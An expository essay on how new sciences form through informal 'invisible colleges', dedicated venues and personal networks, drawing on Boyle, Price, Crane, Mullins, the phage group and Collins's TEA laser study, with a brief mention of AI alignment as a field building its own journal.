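# Invisible colleges, dedicated venues and communication networks in emerging sciences

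## What an invisible college is, and what a venue does

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers who work on the same subject and exchange results and ideas outside formal publication. Members send one another drafts, visit one another's institutions, and often hear of new work long before it is published. Many new sciences begin this way. Dedicated venues, which are the workshops, journals and online channels that researchers set up for their own field, tend to come later.

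Suppose a researcher gets a result after a year's work on a question that perhaps two hundred people in the world study. The nearest established journal belongs to an older discipline, and its editor picks reviewers from that discipline. One reviewer doesn't see why the question matters. Another judges the method by the standards of a different kind of experiment. Neither notices a weak step in the argument, which anyone who had worked on the problem would have spotted. After eight months, the researcher receives a rejection with no useful criticism. During that time the researcher also sent the draft to the thirty or so colleagues who could check it, and they found the weak step within two weeks.

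Those colleagues belong to an invisible college. Their criticism is better than the journal's, but it leaves almost no public record, so a hiring committee, a funder or a student in another country cannot tell that anyone competent has read the paper.

### Boyle's letters and the Royal Society

The phrase "invisible college" comes from the natural philosopher Robert Boyle, who used it at nineteen. In October 1646 he wrote to Isaac Marcombes, a former tutor in Geneva, about a "philosophical college" whose members valued knowledge only so far as it was useful. Boyle asked him to bring good recipes or choice books on practical subjects, which would make him welcome at "our invisible college" (reprinted on the website Technical Education Matters). Boyle mentioned the college again in February 1647 to Francis Tallents, a Cambridge fellow, and in May 1647 to Samuel Hartlib, who ran a large correspondence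 network from London. These three letters are nearly all the evidence of the college, and Hunter (2004), in the biographical dictionary entry *Boyle, Robert*, finds in them only "vague clues as to its personnel and aims".

Popular histories nonetheless trace the Royal Society, which dates from 1660, to the college. The idea goes back to Thomas Birch, Boyle's eighteenth-century editor, who equated the college with a circle of natural philosophers that had met in London from about 1645. Birch hedged the claim, with "probably" in 1744 and "seems to be" in 1756. Historians were still following it in the 1950s, but Syfret disputed it and most specialists now doubt it. The evidence for the London meetings is also thin. *The origins of the Royal Society*, by Syfret, points out that most accounts depend on a letter that the mathematician John Wallis wrote in January 1697, half a century after the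 events.

They agree less about what to put in its place. In *New Light on the Invisible College* (1974), Webster argued for a separate group around Benjamin Worsley, a former army surgeon with a scheme for making saltpetre. Webster placed the group's social base among exiled Irish Protestants in London, listed its likely members and described a programme of experimental work. Hunter replied that the evidence was much weaker than Webster claimed, and that Boyle in those years was writing moral essays and had no working laboratory until 1649. Leng reviews the dispute in the thesis *Benjamin Worsley (1618-1677)* and sides mostly with Hunter, concluding that Worsley was probably the man Boyle had in mind but that the "college" may have meant little more than the letters the two exchanged.

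Boyle's connection to the founding of the Royal Society began after the first invisible college. Around the end of 1655 he moved to Oxford and joined the natural philosophers who met under John Wilkins, a group that had a large part in founding the Society. The first invisible college is therefore poor evidence that informal networks grow into institutions. It may have consisted of little more than two correspondents and a young man's enthusiasm. In 1974 Webster was already complaining that people applied the name "almost indiscriminately to any informal group of scientists".

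### Three definitions and a mailing list

Much of that popularity was due to Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, who revived the phrase in *Little Science, Big Science* in 1963. Price had found that the numbers of scientists and papers doubled every ten to fifteen years. No one could read every paper, and Price argued that researchers coped by sorting themselves into small groups whose members dealt with one another directly.

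*Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) reproduces Price's central passage. Members of his groups circulate preprints (papers shared before or without review) and even "pre-preprints" of results they expect to get soon. They collect invitations to research centres and summer schools, work there for a while with other members, and then move on. They are more loyal to the group than to the university that pays them. After a few years, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". Price was describing an elite, and membership itself conferred prestige.

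The sociologist Diana Crane, whose survey of two research areas became the standard work on the subject, defined an invisible college in 1972 as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area". Elsewhere in the same book, Crane instead uses the term for the network of productive scientists that links separate groups of collaborators. In both senses, the college is open to outside ideas. Crane contrasted it with a "school", whose members accept a leader's system uncritically and shut out other views.

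In a 2006 article, *Modeling the Invisible College*, the information scientist Alesia Zuccala tried to reconcile the definitions. Zuccala defines an invisible college as a group whose members share a subject specialty (a research area small enough for active researchers to know one another's work), often publish on it, and communicate formally and informally toward common goals, even when they work far apart.

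The three definitions would give different results for a case such as a 200-subscriber mailing list on a narrow technical subject. About thirty subscribers post drafts and answer one another in detail. The rest only read, and no two subscribers have ever met.

The list hardly fits Price's description of an invisible college. It circulates drafts, but nobody travels, nobody has worked beside anybody else, and membership carries no prestige because anyone may subscribe. The thirty who post fit Crane's definition, but it is harder to say whether the silent readers do. Researchers faced the same difficulty from the start. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalled a small conference in Price's office at Yale for researchers beginning to work on these networks. In their first studies, they asked whether scientists formed groups in any meaningful sense or simply read each other's work.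 The active members easily fit Zuccala's definition, provided they also publish.

Collins explains in *The TEA Set* (1974) why no amount of data would settle the matter. A social circle is a set of people with denser relations among themselves than with outsiders, so its existence depends on which relations the observer counts. The thirty form a tight cluster if the observer counts replies to drafts, but no group at all if the observer counts visits to one another's laboratories. This choice matters if part of a field's know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it through contact and practice and never fully write it down. A list may then pass on an argument without passing on how to make the apparatus work.

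There is less reason to treat the mailing list as a degenerate modern form if Leng is right about Boyle and Worsley, because the original invisible college was then also mostly correspondence and would also fail Price's test. Lievrouw asked in *Social Media and the Production of Knowledge* (2010) whether participatory online media might be returning science to the small-scale, informal exchange of its early period.

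Harvey's more basic complaint is that the concept is loose enough to fit almost any field after the fact. Researchers assume that fast-growing sciences need invisible colleges, look for one in each such science, and find it because terms like "research area" and "leader" are so elastic. The networks can still be real, but finding one in a successful field shows little unless the study also looked at fields that failed. The foreword to Price's reissued book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, mentions a bibliography of some 300 articles and monographs on invisible colleges.

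### Why size matters

Price put the upper limit of an invisible college at around one hundred members, the largest group "that can be handled by interpersonal relationships". A limit makes sense because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the membership. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 people and 44,850 for 300, so tripling the membership brings about nine times the pairs.

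Taken literally, Price's description means that everybody in the group works with everybody else. If they do this over, say, five years, each member of a group of 100 has to work with 99 colleagues, or about twenty a year, which is strenuous but imaginable for someone who travels a lot. In a group of 300, it is about sixty a year, more than one a week, which leaves no time for research. The formula doesn't single out 100, however, because the number of pairs increases smoothly with group size. The limit on group size depends on how much time each relationship takes. Email makes it much easier to send a draft to 300 people, but reading one carefully takes as long as before.

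A field can outgrow the limit in two ways. The first is to split into groups, which is roughly the structure Crane described. Three groups of 100 contain 14,850 pairs of members, about a third as many as an undivided field of 300. If five leading members of each group also keep in touch with their counterparts in the other two, that adds only 75 pairs. But almost everything one group learns about another then passes through those fifteen people, who become gatekeepers whether or not they want to be.

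The other way is to build a hub, such as a journal or forum. If all 300 people read it, the field needs 300 reading habits instead of 44,850 relationships, and a newcomer who knows nobody can join by reading. But a hub carries only what people write down, and somebody still has to decide what goes into it.

### The functions of a venue

Venues do several different jobs, and a good deal of confusion about whether a new field "needs a journal" comes from running them together.

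One function of a venue is registration, the public record of who reported a result first. Price thought scientists began writing papers mainly for this reason, and that the spread of news was a by-product. Another function is certification, the signal that qualified people have checked a work and found it sound. Journals certify work through peer review. An editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers who know the subject, they report on its faults, and the editor accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. A venue also spreads news, where speed matters more than polish, and archives work, keeping a stable copy that people can find and cite decades later. It can also bring people together, so that they argue, find collaborators and learn things nobody has written down.

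An archival venue publishes the permanent version of record, and authors may not publish the same work elsewhere afterwards. Many workshops (small meetings on one topic, often attached to a larger conference) are deliberately non-archival, so authors can present unfinished work, get feedback, and still submit the finished paper to a journal. A preprint server is a website that hosts preprints publicly, usually after a brief check that they are on topic and not plainly nonsense.

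| | Registration | Certification | Spreading news | Archiving | Bringing people together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Weak: dated but private | None | Fast, to one reader or a few | Only if someone keeps it | Two people at a time |
| Workshop | Partial: the programme lists who spoke | Light: a committee selects | Fast, to those in the room | Often none, by design | Strong |
| Preprint server | Strong: public and dated | None beyond screening | Fast and wide | Good, though not the version of record | Little |
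| Forum | Good: public and dated | Informal: votes and comments | Fast, to regular readers | As long as the host keeps it running | In writing only |
| Journal | Strong | Strong, if the reviewers are competent | Slow | Strong | Little |

A new field can put together most of this with few resources. A preprint server, a forum and an annual workshop cover every column except certification, for which they offer only a committee's quick selection and the opinions of whoever happened to comment. Harvey's criticism of writers on invisible colleges applies here as well. They tended to assume that a result counted as knowledge once it had circulated among the members, and they left out the step of establishing that it was right.

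Certification is also the function that a small field finds hardest to provide for itself. If the field relies on outside reviewers, it gets reports from people who don't understand the work, as the researcher with the new result did. If it founds its own journal, the reviewers will understand the work, but they will be the author's friends, rivals and former co-authors. If everyone has worked with everyone else, as Price describes, no disinterested expert is left. Crane saw this danger in schools, which could start their own journals to avoid referees from other areas. An outsider therefore can't tell from the existence of a dedicated journal alone whether a field has found competent reviewers or stopped listening to anyone else.

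AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, is a present-day field with this problem. It developed at workshops and on online forums, including the Alignment Forum, a site launched in 2018 where only approved members can post directly. Its researchers could circulate and discuss their work quickly long before some of them began to build a peer-reviewed journal for the field in 2026.

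## Accounts of the stages by which a specialty forms

Sociologists have tried to work out how a specialty grows from two or three members to two hundred, and at what point a course, a conference or a journal appears. The two best-known accounts, by Diana Crane and Nicholas Mullins, date from the early 1970s. Crane and Mullins had both attended the small conference in Price's office at Yale.

### Crane's growth curve

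In Crane's account, people mostly enter a research area through contact with someone already in it. Every member can interest colleagues and students in the problem, so a larger area recruits faster. Recruitment slows once most of the people who might join have joined, or once the good problems run out. The result is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, which Crane took over from Price:

N(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

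Here N(t) is the number of people who have entered the area by time t, and K is the ceiling that this number approaches. N(t) reaches half of K at time t0. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718.

Suppose an area will eventually draw 200 people, r is 0.5 a year, and the halfway point comes in year 10. In year 5 the exponent, −0.5 × (5 − 10), is 2.5, and e^2.5 is about 12.2, so N is 200/13.2, or about 15 people. The same formula gives 1 person in year 0, 100 in year 10, 185 in year 15 and 199 in year 20. Recruitment is about 7 people a year in year 5, peaks at 25 in year 10, and falls back to 7 by year 15.

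In the 1972 book, Crane matched each part of the curve with a form of social organisation. On the flat early stretch, a new idea attracts a handful of people who have little or no organisation. During the steep rise, groups of collaborators form around a few productive scientists, who do much of the recruiting, and an invisible college links the groups. As growth slackens, members have solved the main problems, so they specialise further and argue over results that don't fit. In the last phase the area is exhausted and people leave. (If N counts everyone who has ever published in the area, it can't fall, and the departures show up only as a flat line.)

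A specialty's ideas tend to appear well before most of its researchers join. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, examined twenty-five years of publications in one problem area of sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 percent of the area's eventual authors had published in it. In the worked example, 5 percent is ten people, and the area reaches that number soon after year 4. Most of those who join later work out the consequences of ideas that are already there. Crane described growth as "the exploitation of intellectual innovations by a particular type of social community".

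The claim about contact can be tested against how membership grows. If newcomers came across the problem on their own at a steady rate, membership would rise in a straight line. According to Harvey, Crane argued that areas whose researchers had few personal ties did grow this way, while well-connected areas followed the S-curve.

### Mullins's four stages

While Crane counted people and papers, Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, sorted the ties between people into four kinds. Two scientists may discuss their current research seriously, write a paper together, work in the same laboratory, or be teacher and student. A specialty forms as these ties multiply and become harder to break. Harvey sets out the stages, which Mullins revised in a 1973 book on American sociology, roughly as follows.

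| Stage | Who is in contact | Signs of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Perhaps nobody: two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in a new way, but may not know each other | Short commitments, little coordination, no groups of students |
| Network | Pairs and threes who talk regularly and recruit one another | A research success that draws others in; later, an explicit programme |
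| Cluster | Three or more PhDs with graduate students, at one or a few institutions | Members and outsiders use a name for the group; co-authorship is common |
| Specialty | Researchers at many institutions, who know at least some of one another's work | A regular process for training people and recruiting them into posts that belong to the specialty |

Mullins's name for the first stage, "normal", is confusing because he was building on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who used "normal science" to mean steady puzzle-solving within a framework that everyone accepts. Mullins's normal stage is closer to the disorganised period before such a framework exists. Puzzle-solving comes only in the last stage, the specialty.

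Most groups never become specialties. According to Mullins, a network needs a breakthrough to develop further, as well as a place to train students, an organiser, money and some luck. He guessed that the most important factor was whether the members had a new theoretical orientation to guide them or were moving from one research problem to the next. Groups that succeed lose their community spirit as their students find jobs elsewhere and the specialty becomes too large and scattered for its members to remain close.

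### The phage group

Mullins derived the stages mainly from one case, a group of scientists who used phages, viruses that infect bacteria, to study how genes work. *The development of a scientific specialty* treats this group as one of the origins of molecular biology.

Its central figure was Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology. The main source for the early years is *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who was working on phage in New York. Luria later remarked that probably nobody else was then studying phage with the questions of molecular biology in mind. The two spent the summer of 1941 experimenting together at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island.

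Luria and Delbrück's breakthrough came in 1943. Some bacteria survive exposure to phage and pass the resistance on, but nobody knew whether contact with the phage caused the resistance or whether it had already arisen by chance. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few cells, then exposing them all to phage and counting the survivors. If contact caused resistance, the counts would differ only by sampling error. If resistance arose by random mutation during growth, the counts would vary widely, because an early mutant would leave many descendants and a late one few. Delbrück sent back the full mathematical theory two weeks after hearing of the idea. The counts did vary widely, which was the first real evidence that bacteria have genes.

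That same year they brought in Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. Delbrück joked that the group consisted of two enemy aliens "and another misfit in society".

Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so laboratories could not compare measurements or build on each other's results. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", under which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and a single host, strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. This let laboratories combine their results even if their researchers never met. The agreement took hold quickly. Notes from summer visitors in the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) show that several were using the shared strains. Jean Palmer was trying to standardise a method for staining strain B. Joseph Reynolds, from Delbrück's university, bred a version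 of strain B that resisted all seven phages, and labelled each step in a notation that two other researchers had devised.

Recruits were harder to find. Delbrück held a junior post in physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he had no biology students and found only one recruit. Mullins credits him with seeing early on that recruiting through graduate students, the usual route, would be too slow to sustain the momentum of the first discoveries. To recruit faster, Delbrück began teaching a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in 1945. Applicants had to pass a test of "facility in the processes of multiplication and division of large numbers" and some calculus, which suited physicists better than most biologists. Over 40 percent of the group Mullins studied were physicists.

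The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 students. The first meeting, in Nashville in 1947, attracted eight people. From 1950 the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor and eventually drew hundreds. Members also kept up with one another's work through an informal newsletter.

Mullins found that turnover in the phage group was high, that most of its earliest members did not stay with phage research, and that at any given time the network consisted largely of groups of two or three. But the set of strains, the course and the summer meeting place persisted. If this is typical, a census of members would miss much of what holds a young specialty together.

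It is hard to judge how much the course contributed, because people who give up part of a summer to learn phage methods are already interested in phage. According to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, at least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten courses became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, a high proportion for a few weeks' teaching. The physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947, but by Harvey's account he and Delbrück were among a circle of physicists who had decided as early as 1933–34 that the future of their subject lay in biology. The course can hardly have converted Szilard to the idea, though it may have taught him how to do the experiments.

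### Coherent groups and movements

In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Mullins and the psychologist Belver Griffith then compared several tightly knit groups from different sciences, including the phage group. Each had a geographical centre, a fairly short period of intense activity, and acknowledged leaders who supplied ideas and did the organising. They suggested that such groups may be much the same throughout science.

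The geographical centre is the most interesting item on that list, since Price's invisible colleges were supposed to free scientists from their home institutions. Cold Spring Harbor suggests how a group can have a centre without tying its members to one institution. Hardly anyone in the early phage group worked there all year, but they could all go there. The finding is limited, however, because Griffith and Mullins picked groups that were already known for their coherence, and it isn't surprising that coherent groups have leaders and a meeting place.

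More than thirty years later, Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated new fields as a kind of social movement. The movements they describe are organised and temporary, and promote a programme that other researchers in the field resist, so the theory leaves out new specialties that meet no resistance. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Frickel, quotes the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as jobs, funding and prestige, if it has places where members can stay in contact with potential recruits, and if members connect its ideas to the concerns of people in the field.

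The phage group fits three of these propositions well. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half of Delbrück's salary at Vanderbilt so that he could spend half his time on biology. The summer course gave the group a place for sustained contact with recruits. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) presented heredity as a problem that might interest physicists, and recruitment picked up. The proposition about status fits less well because Delbrück, an instructor in Nashville, was not a high-status figure, though he had the backing of an influential foundation.

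Frickel and Gross disagree with Mullins about what drives the process. Mullins held that the passage from one stage to the next regulates itself and can be explained without reference to individual personalities or the wider society. That is hard to reconcile with Mullins's own description of Delbrück's vigorous recruiting. Harvey goes further and sees the whole episode as a planned takeover of part of biology by physicists. This fits the view Frickel gave Muehlhauser, that winning ideas are the ones "whose champions strategically organize support for their projects".

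### Does the venue come before the growth?

None of these writers gives a date by which a field should have a journal, but their accounts have different implications for what a new venue means.

In Crane's model, growth depends on personal contact, so a workshop or summer school that brings outsiders together with members should speed up growth. A journal matters less at the start, when everyone involved can exchange drafts, and becomes useful once the area is too large for that. Crane thought that a core of journals repeats the important messages often enough for interested scientists to receive some of them and keep working on the problems. On this view, a journal is mostly a result of growth and helps to sustain it. The exception is when an inward-looking school founds a journal to escape outside referees, in which case the journal is a sign of isolation.

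In Mullins's account, a training venue helps turn a network into a cluster. Formal institutions belong to the last stage, when the specialty has regular posts and no longer depends on personal contacts. A journal would normally be one of these institutions, and so a sign that the specialty is established. If Griffith and Mullins are right that the intense period is short, a journal founded in the last stage may begin publishing after the most exciting work is over.

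Frickel and Gross give venues the largest causal role, since places to meet recruits are one of their conditions for success. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on their paper, lists money and opportunities for publication as the two fundamental resources. A movement that meets resistance can't rely on the established journals, so it has a reason to start its own while it is still small. The notes also mention that lower-status members often run the conferences and do the editing.

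The phage group's history supports an early role for courses and a late one for journals. The summer course first ran in 1945, a year before Mullins dates the start of regular communication among phage workers. It had run twice by the time of the first phage meeting, which drew eight people. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* did not appear until 1959. Because the course preceded most of the group's growth, it did not merely reflect the group's size. This doesn't show that the course caused the growth, because a good result and Schrödinger's book also preceded it.

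Logistic growth makes it harder to tell whether a workshop helped a specialty grow. Suppose the founders in the worked example set up a workshop in year 5, when the area has 15 members and gains about 7 a year. Even if the workshop has no effect, the area will be gaining 25 a year by year 10, and the founders will naturally credit the workshop. If the workshop instead raised r from 0.5 to 0.7, the area would have about 80 members in year 8 instead of 54. An observer could detect this effect only by knowing how the area would have grown without the workshop, which nobody knows in year 5.

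### What the curves and cases can support

Quite different growth curves look alike over a short period. A second area with the same growth rate but a ceiling of 2,000 people would reach its halfway point in about year 14.6. In year 5 it would have 16 members, compared with 15 in the area that will stop at 200. By year 10 they would have 182 and 100. During the first few years, when people are deciding whether to found a journal, they cannot tell from the curve how large the field will become.

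A logistic curve is also almost straight around its midpoint. The smaller area gains between 22 and 25 people a year from year 8 to year 12, so a researcher with data only for those years could reasonably fit a straight line. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom raised this objection in a review of Crane's book, where he said he thought linear or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs "just as well". Chubin (1985) quotes the review at length in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*. The objection damages the argument that personal contact matters, which relied partly on the contrast between linear and logistic growth.

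The counts behind the curves also depend on the analyst. Chubin reports Gilbert and Woolgar's criticism that specialties have no natural boundary. The analyst has to decide which papers belong, and a broader or narrower choice changes the shape of the curve. It also changes who looks central, since authors who publish a single paper and move on may appear marginal only because of where the analyst set the boundary.

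Looking back in 1989, Crane called the model "in a sense, highly speculative" and said that the data at the time had been very limited. The model describes change over time, but the studies behind it each observed an area at a single point in time. They therefore cannot rule out another of Hagstrom's doubts, that a poorly connected area may simply be very young or very old. Its weak ties would then result from its stage and would not support Crane's suggestion that networks are a necessary condition for growth. Crane nevertheless thought that later studies had mostly supported the book.

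The main problem with Mullins's stages is selection. Mullins started from a group whose three founders went on to share a Nobel Prize, and a model built from such a group will naturally have a final stage called "specialty". Some fields faded even though they had their own venues, and the model can't show whether the groups that failed had skipped a stage or had gone through the same ones and then had bad luck. Phyllis Margaretten, another of the visitors to Cold Spring Harbor in 1945, met the same selection problem when trying to study one of several new viruses that the phage course had turned up. The virus formed visible spots on a plate only if the broth and salt were right, and it would not yield a decent stock in liquid. Margaretten's note in the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory report suggests that the standard laboratory viruses may be easy to handle because investigators throw out the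 difficult ones "at an early stage".

Hindsight makes the selection worse. Harvey points out that people identified the phage group as a group only afterwards, and that Mullins relied mainly on secondary sources. Mullins's rules for deciding which scholars belonged together were loose. He counted two theorists as similar if they cited similar sources, were colleagues or teacher and student, or if they or others thought their work was alike. Under such rules, almost any set of successful scholars can be arranged into a network that becomes a cluster.

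Mullins tried to extend the four-stage model to sociology. He thought that the sociologists at the University of Chicago between 1892 and 1935 closely resembled a group moving through the stages, though he allowed that the case needed more study. In his account, the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead helped to break up the group and reduced its intake of graduate students in the 1930s. Harvey, who has studied the Chicago sociologists, objects that Mullins left out the Depression and the 1934 retirement of Robert Park, one of the group's leading figures. He judges the account too inaccurate to test the model.

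Frickel and Gross illustrate their propositions with failed movements as well as successful ones, which is an improvement. The propositions are still a starting point, as Muehlhauser notes, and do not come from a systematic comparison. Frickel said in the interview that case studies by design do not produce general knowledge, and that he would rather see studies that compare disciplines and countries. He also wanted to know whether movements come in waves, as political protests do. New interdisciplinary social sciences seem to cluster in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, which would suggest that conditions outside a field affect its chances. The obstacle was identifying movements systematically across disciplines and decades, because a list compiled from journals and departments would omit every movement that failed before it had either.

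## What surveys, author counts and interviews show about informal networks

The simplest way to find out who works with whom is to read the names on papers. Price tried this in 1966 with Donald Beaver, another historian of science. They chose a group of biochemists who studied how cells turn food into usable energy and exchanged memos through a scheme run by the US National Institutes of Health. They found a small core of very active researchers and a much larger floating population whose names appeared on only one or two memos.

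Most of the names belonged to people who took part only briefly. This is closer to what Mullins found in the phage group, which had high turnover and clusters of two or three, than to the groups Price had described three years earlier, in which all the important members had worked with one another. Price's description may have been true of the core.

Author lists don't show why people disappear from them. A student who left science after one memo looks the same as a senior researcher who stopped writing memos but kept telephoning the core members every week. *The role of professional networks and institutional prestige*, a 2026 study of scholars' first job moves, calls co-authorship "just the visible tip of a much larger iceberg". Mentors, former colleagues and conference acquaintances may never write a paper together, and some people on a long author list have barely met.

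### Asking scientists whom they talk to

Crane used a survey to try to find the ties that author lists leave out. According to Harvey's glossary, it covered 221 authors in rural sociology, who studied how farmers adopt new methods, and 102 in mathematics. Crane combined questionnaires about personal ties with counts of publications and citations.

In a 1969 paper on one of these areas, Crane set two conditions for saying that a research area has a social organisation. People who have published in the area should have more ties with one another than with people who haven't, and some of them should take part more than others. By a simple count, the area failed the first condition, because respondents named scientists who had never published in it as often as they named those who had.

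A simple count of contacts may be the wrong measure, though, because there are far more scientists outside any area than inside it. Suppose each of 221 authors names ten people, five from the area and five from 10,000 scientists elsewhere. Each author has named one in 44 of the other authors, but only one in 2,000 of the outsiders. Ties inside the area are about 45 times as dense, although half of each author's contacts are outside it. Crane concluded that the area resembled a social circle, a group with no clear boundary.

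The second condition held up better. Crane also traced indirect ties, in which one scientist names a second, who names a third. A less productive scientist with a tie to even one of the highly productive ones joined a large network of communication and influence. Suppose ten productive scientists all know one another, and 200 others don't know each other but each know just one of the ten. Any two of the 200 are at most three steps apart, but if the ten retire, no ties remain among the 200.

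Crane knew that the answers might be unreliable. Collins quotes the 1972 book's admission that scientists may forget some contacts and may be readier to report prestigious contacts than obscure ones. Highly productive scientists tend to be prestigious, so this bias would make them look central even if everyone actually got their ideas from colleagues in nearby offices.

Susan Crawford asked sleep researchers whom they had contacted at least three times in the past year, and drew the network from their answers. The core consisted of scientists who had that much contact with at least six others.

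Collins objected that Crawford's threshold of three contacts a year was arbitrary, and wanted to know how much the network would change with a threshold of two or four. Suppose two clusters of sleep researchers are linked only by a pair who spoke three times last year. Crawford's rule makes the clusters one network, but a threshold of four would make them two. The definition of the core has a similar problem. It includes someone who spoke three times to each of six colleagues, a total of 18 contacts, but excludes someone who spoke ten times to each of five, a total of 50.

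A threshold also discards occasional contacts, which may be the ones that bring in new ideas. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that the only link between two groups will almost always be a weak one. If Ann works closely with both Bob and Carol, then Bob and Carol will probably get to know each other. So if Bob belongs to another group, Ann's close colleagues will soon know him too, and she will no longer be the only link between the groups. A chain of weak ties therefore reaches much further than a chain of strong ties, which soon leads back to where it started.

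Crane had considered it an advantage that a questionnaire picks up the most important influences and leaves out the minor ones. Collins, drawing on Granovetter's argument, considered it a weakness, because an idea that is really new to a field probably came from someone the field had little contact with, and respondents are least likely to remember that person.

### Useful accidents

In *Planned and Unplanned Scientific Communication*, about a decade before Crane's survey, Menzel's team at Columbia University interviewed biochemists, chemists and zoologists at one prominent American university. They asked each scientist to recount the last time that some "unlooked-for piece of information" had turned out to bear on their work, rather than asking for names. After excluding news from routine reading, conferences and colleagues in the same department, they had 35 usable accounts.

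One zoologist went to another institute to buy wire and talked about his research with the man selling it. The man gave him a hint that solved a recording problem which, by the zoologist's account, had baffled scientists for twenty years. A chemist learned of a new separation method from a friend who had been touring European laboratories and drinking beer with the people who worked there. The friend had no use for the method but mentioned it because he knew the chemist needed one.

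About half of the news that scientists heard from other people was already in print. They had missed it because each defined their interests in such an individual way that no index or journal matched them. Friends in neighbouring specialties knew what each scientist was looking for, and were better than indexes or journals at pointing out relevant work.

Menzel suggested that coming across useful news may happen quite regularly for a department even if it looks like luck for one scientist. For example, if a stray piece of news has a 2 percent chance of being useful to any one person, the chance that it will be useful to at least one person in a department of 20 who pass news on is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent.

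Menzel also asked when the scientists had last gone outside the literature to answer a specific question. In two-thirds of the cases, they wanted something that was unlikely to be in print or very hard to find there, mostly practical details about techniques and equipment. He warned that all these counts were only illustrations because the interviewers had kept changing their questions. Still, the scientists' accounts suggest that they sought a kind of knowledge that a list of contacts doesn't describe. Crane later said that the early network studies had focused upon how scientists communicated and "much less upon what they communicate".

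### Seven laboratories and a laser

Harry Collins, a sociologist then at the University of Bath, wanted to follow one piece of know-how from laboratory to laboratory. He chose the know-how for building a transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had acquired it by whether its laser worked.

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. But at higher pressure, an electric current through the gas tends to collapse into a spark-like arc instead of spreading evenly, as the laser requires. The TEA laser avoids this with pulses too short for an arc to build up, and it sends the current across the laser instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", first got one to work in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment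 cost only £500 to £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins looked for every British laboratory that had built or was trying to build a TEA laser. He asked each one for the names of others and found seven: five university departments and two government laboratories. He then checked the list in three other ways. He found three of the seven through a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, four through a search of grant applications, and one through a search for papers that cited the original articles. None of these checks revealed a laboratory he had missed. A network drawn from citations would have left out six of the seven, partly because some groups that used the laser cited papers in other fields.

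Collins interviewed members of all seven, toured their laboratories, and later interviewed at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded, apart from Origin, had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers.

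He counted twelve links through which usable know-how had passed. Four involved someone working at the source laboratory for a time, for instance on a visiting fellowship or a student placement. A survey that ranks ties by how often people are in contact would miss these links or record a year at the laboratory as a single contact.

Most of the links predated the laser. Six grew out of earlier exchanges about other equipment, and five depended on direct or indirect acquaintance. One existed because a member of the laboratory that needed help had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source. Only one began with a letter to a stranger, and it was shaky until students went to work there.

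The seven British laboratories hardly helped one another. All the others knew about one defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Grimbledon". Among the other six, there were eight pairs, out of a possible 15, in which the two laboratories did not know that they were both working on TEA lasers.

A newsletter or a small annual meeting would probably not have solved this. Collins's interviews similarly let the laboratories know who else was in the field, but they arranged no new contacts. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and again no contact followed. The laboratories could also have got the full list from Grimbledon at any time, but had not made a point of asking.

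The main reason was that the universities worried a bigger laboratory would pick up their ideas and get ahead of them. Nearly all of them told Collins that anyone could come and look around, and nobody reported a flat refusal. But some hosts showed visitors only part of the equipment, or answered questions without volunteering anything, which worked well because visitors didn't know what to ask. One scientist said he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

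Grimbledon could be generous because it was so far ahead that no university threatened its standing. It became the gatekeeper for the whole country, and the enquiries eventually became such a burden that it grew harder to reach. Similarly, one of the laser's inventors had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement and done no development work. When a field depends on one open source of information, the field's growth takes up time that the people there could spend improving the technique.

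### Why the papers were not enough

The simplest explanation for the failure of written sources is that authors left things out on purpose, and the interviews contain plenty of evidence for this. Several scientists thought the early articles would have misled anyone who relied on them, and Collins judged that their authors had meant them almost entirely as priority claims. A member of Origin said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The articles provided registration, in the sense used for venues, but did little to spread the method.

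Longer and more honest articles would not have been enough, because some of the knowledge was tacit. In some cases the people who had built the laser did not know what made it work. A scientist at Origin realised, only because of previous experience, that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. One British group, which took up the problem too late to be among the seven, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser. It failed, and the group gave up because nobody could say why.

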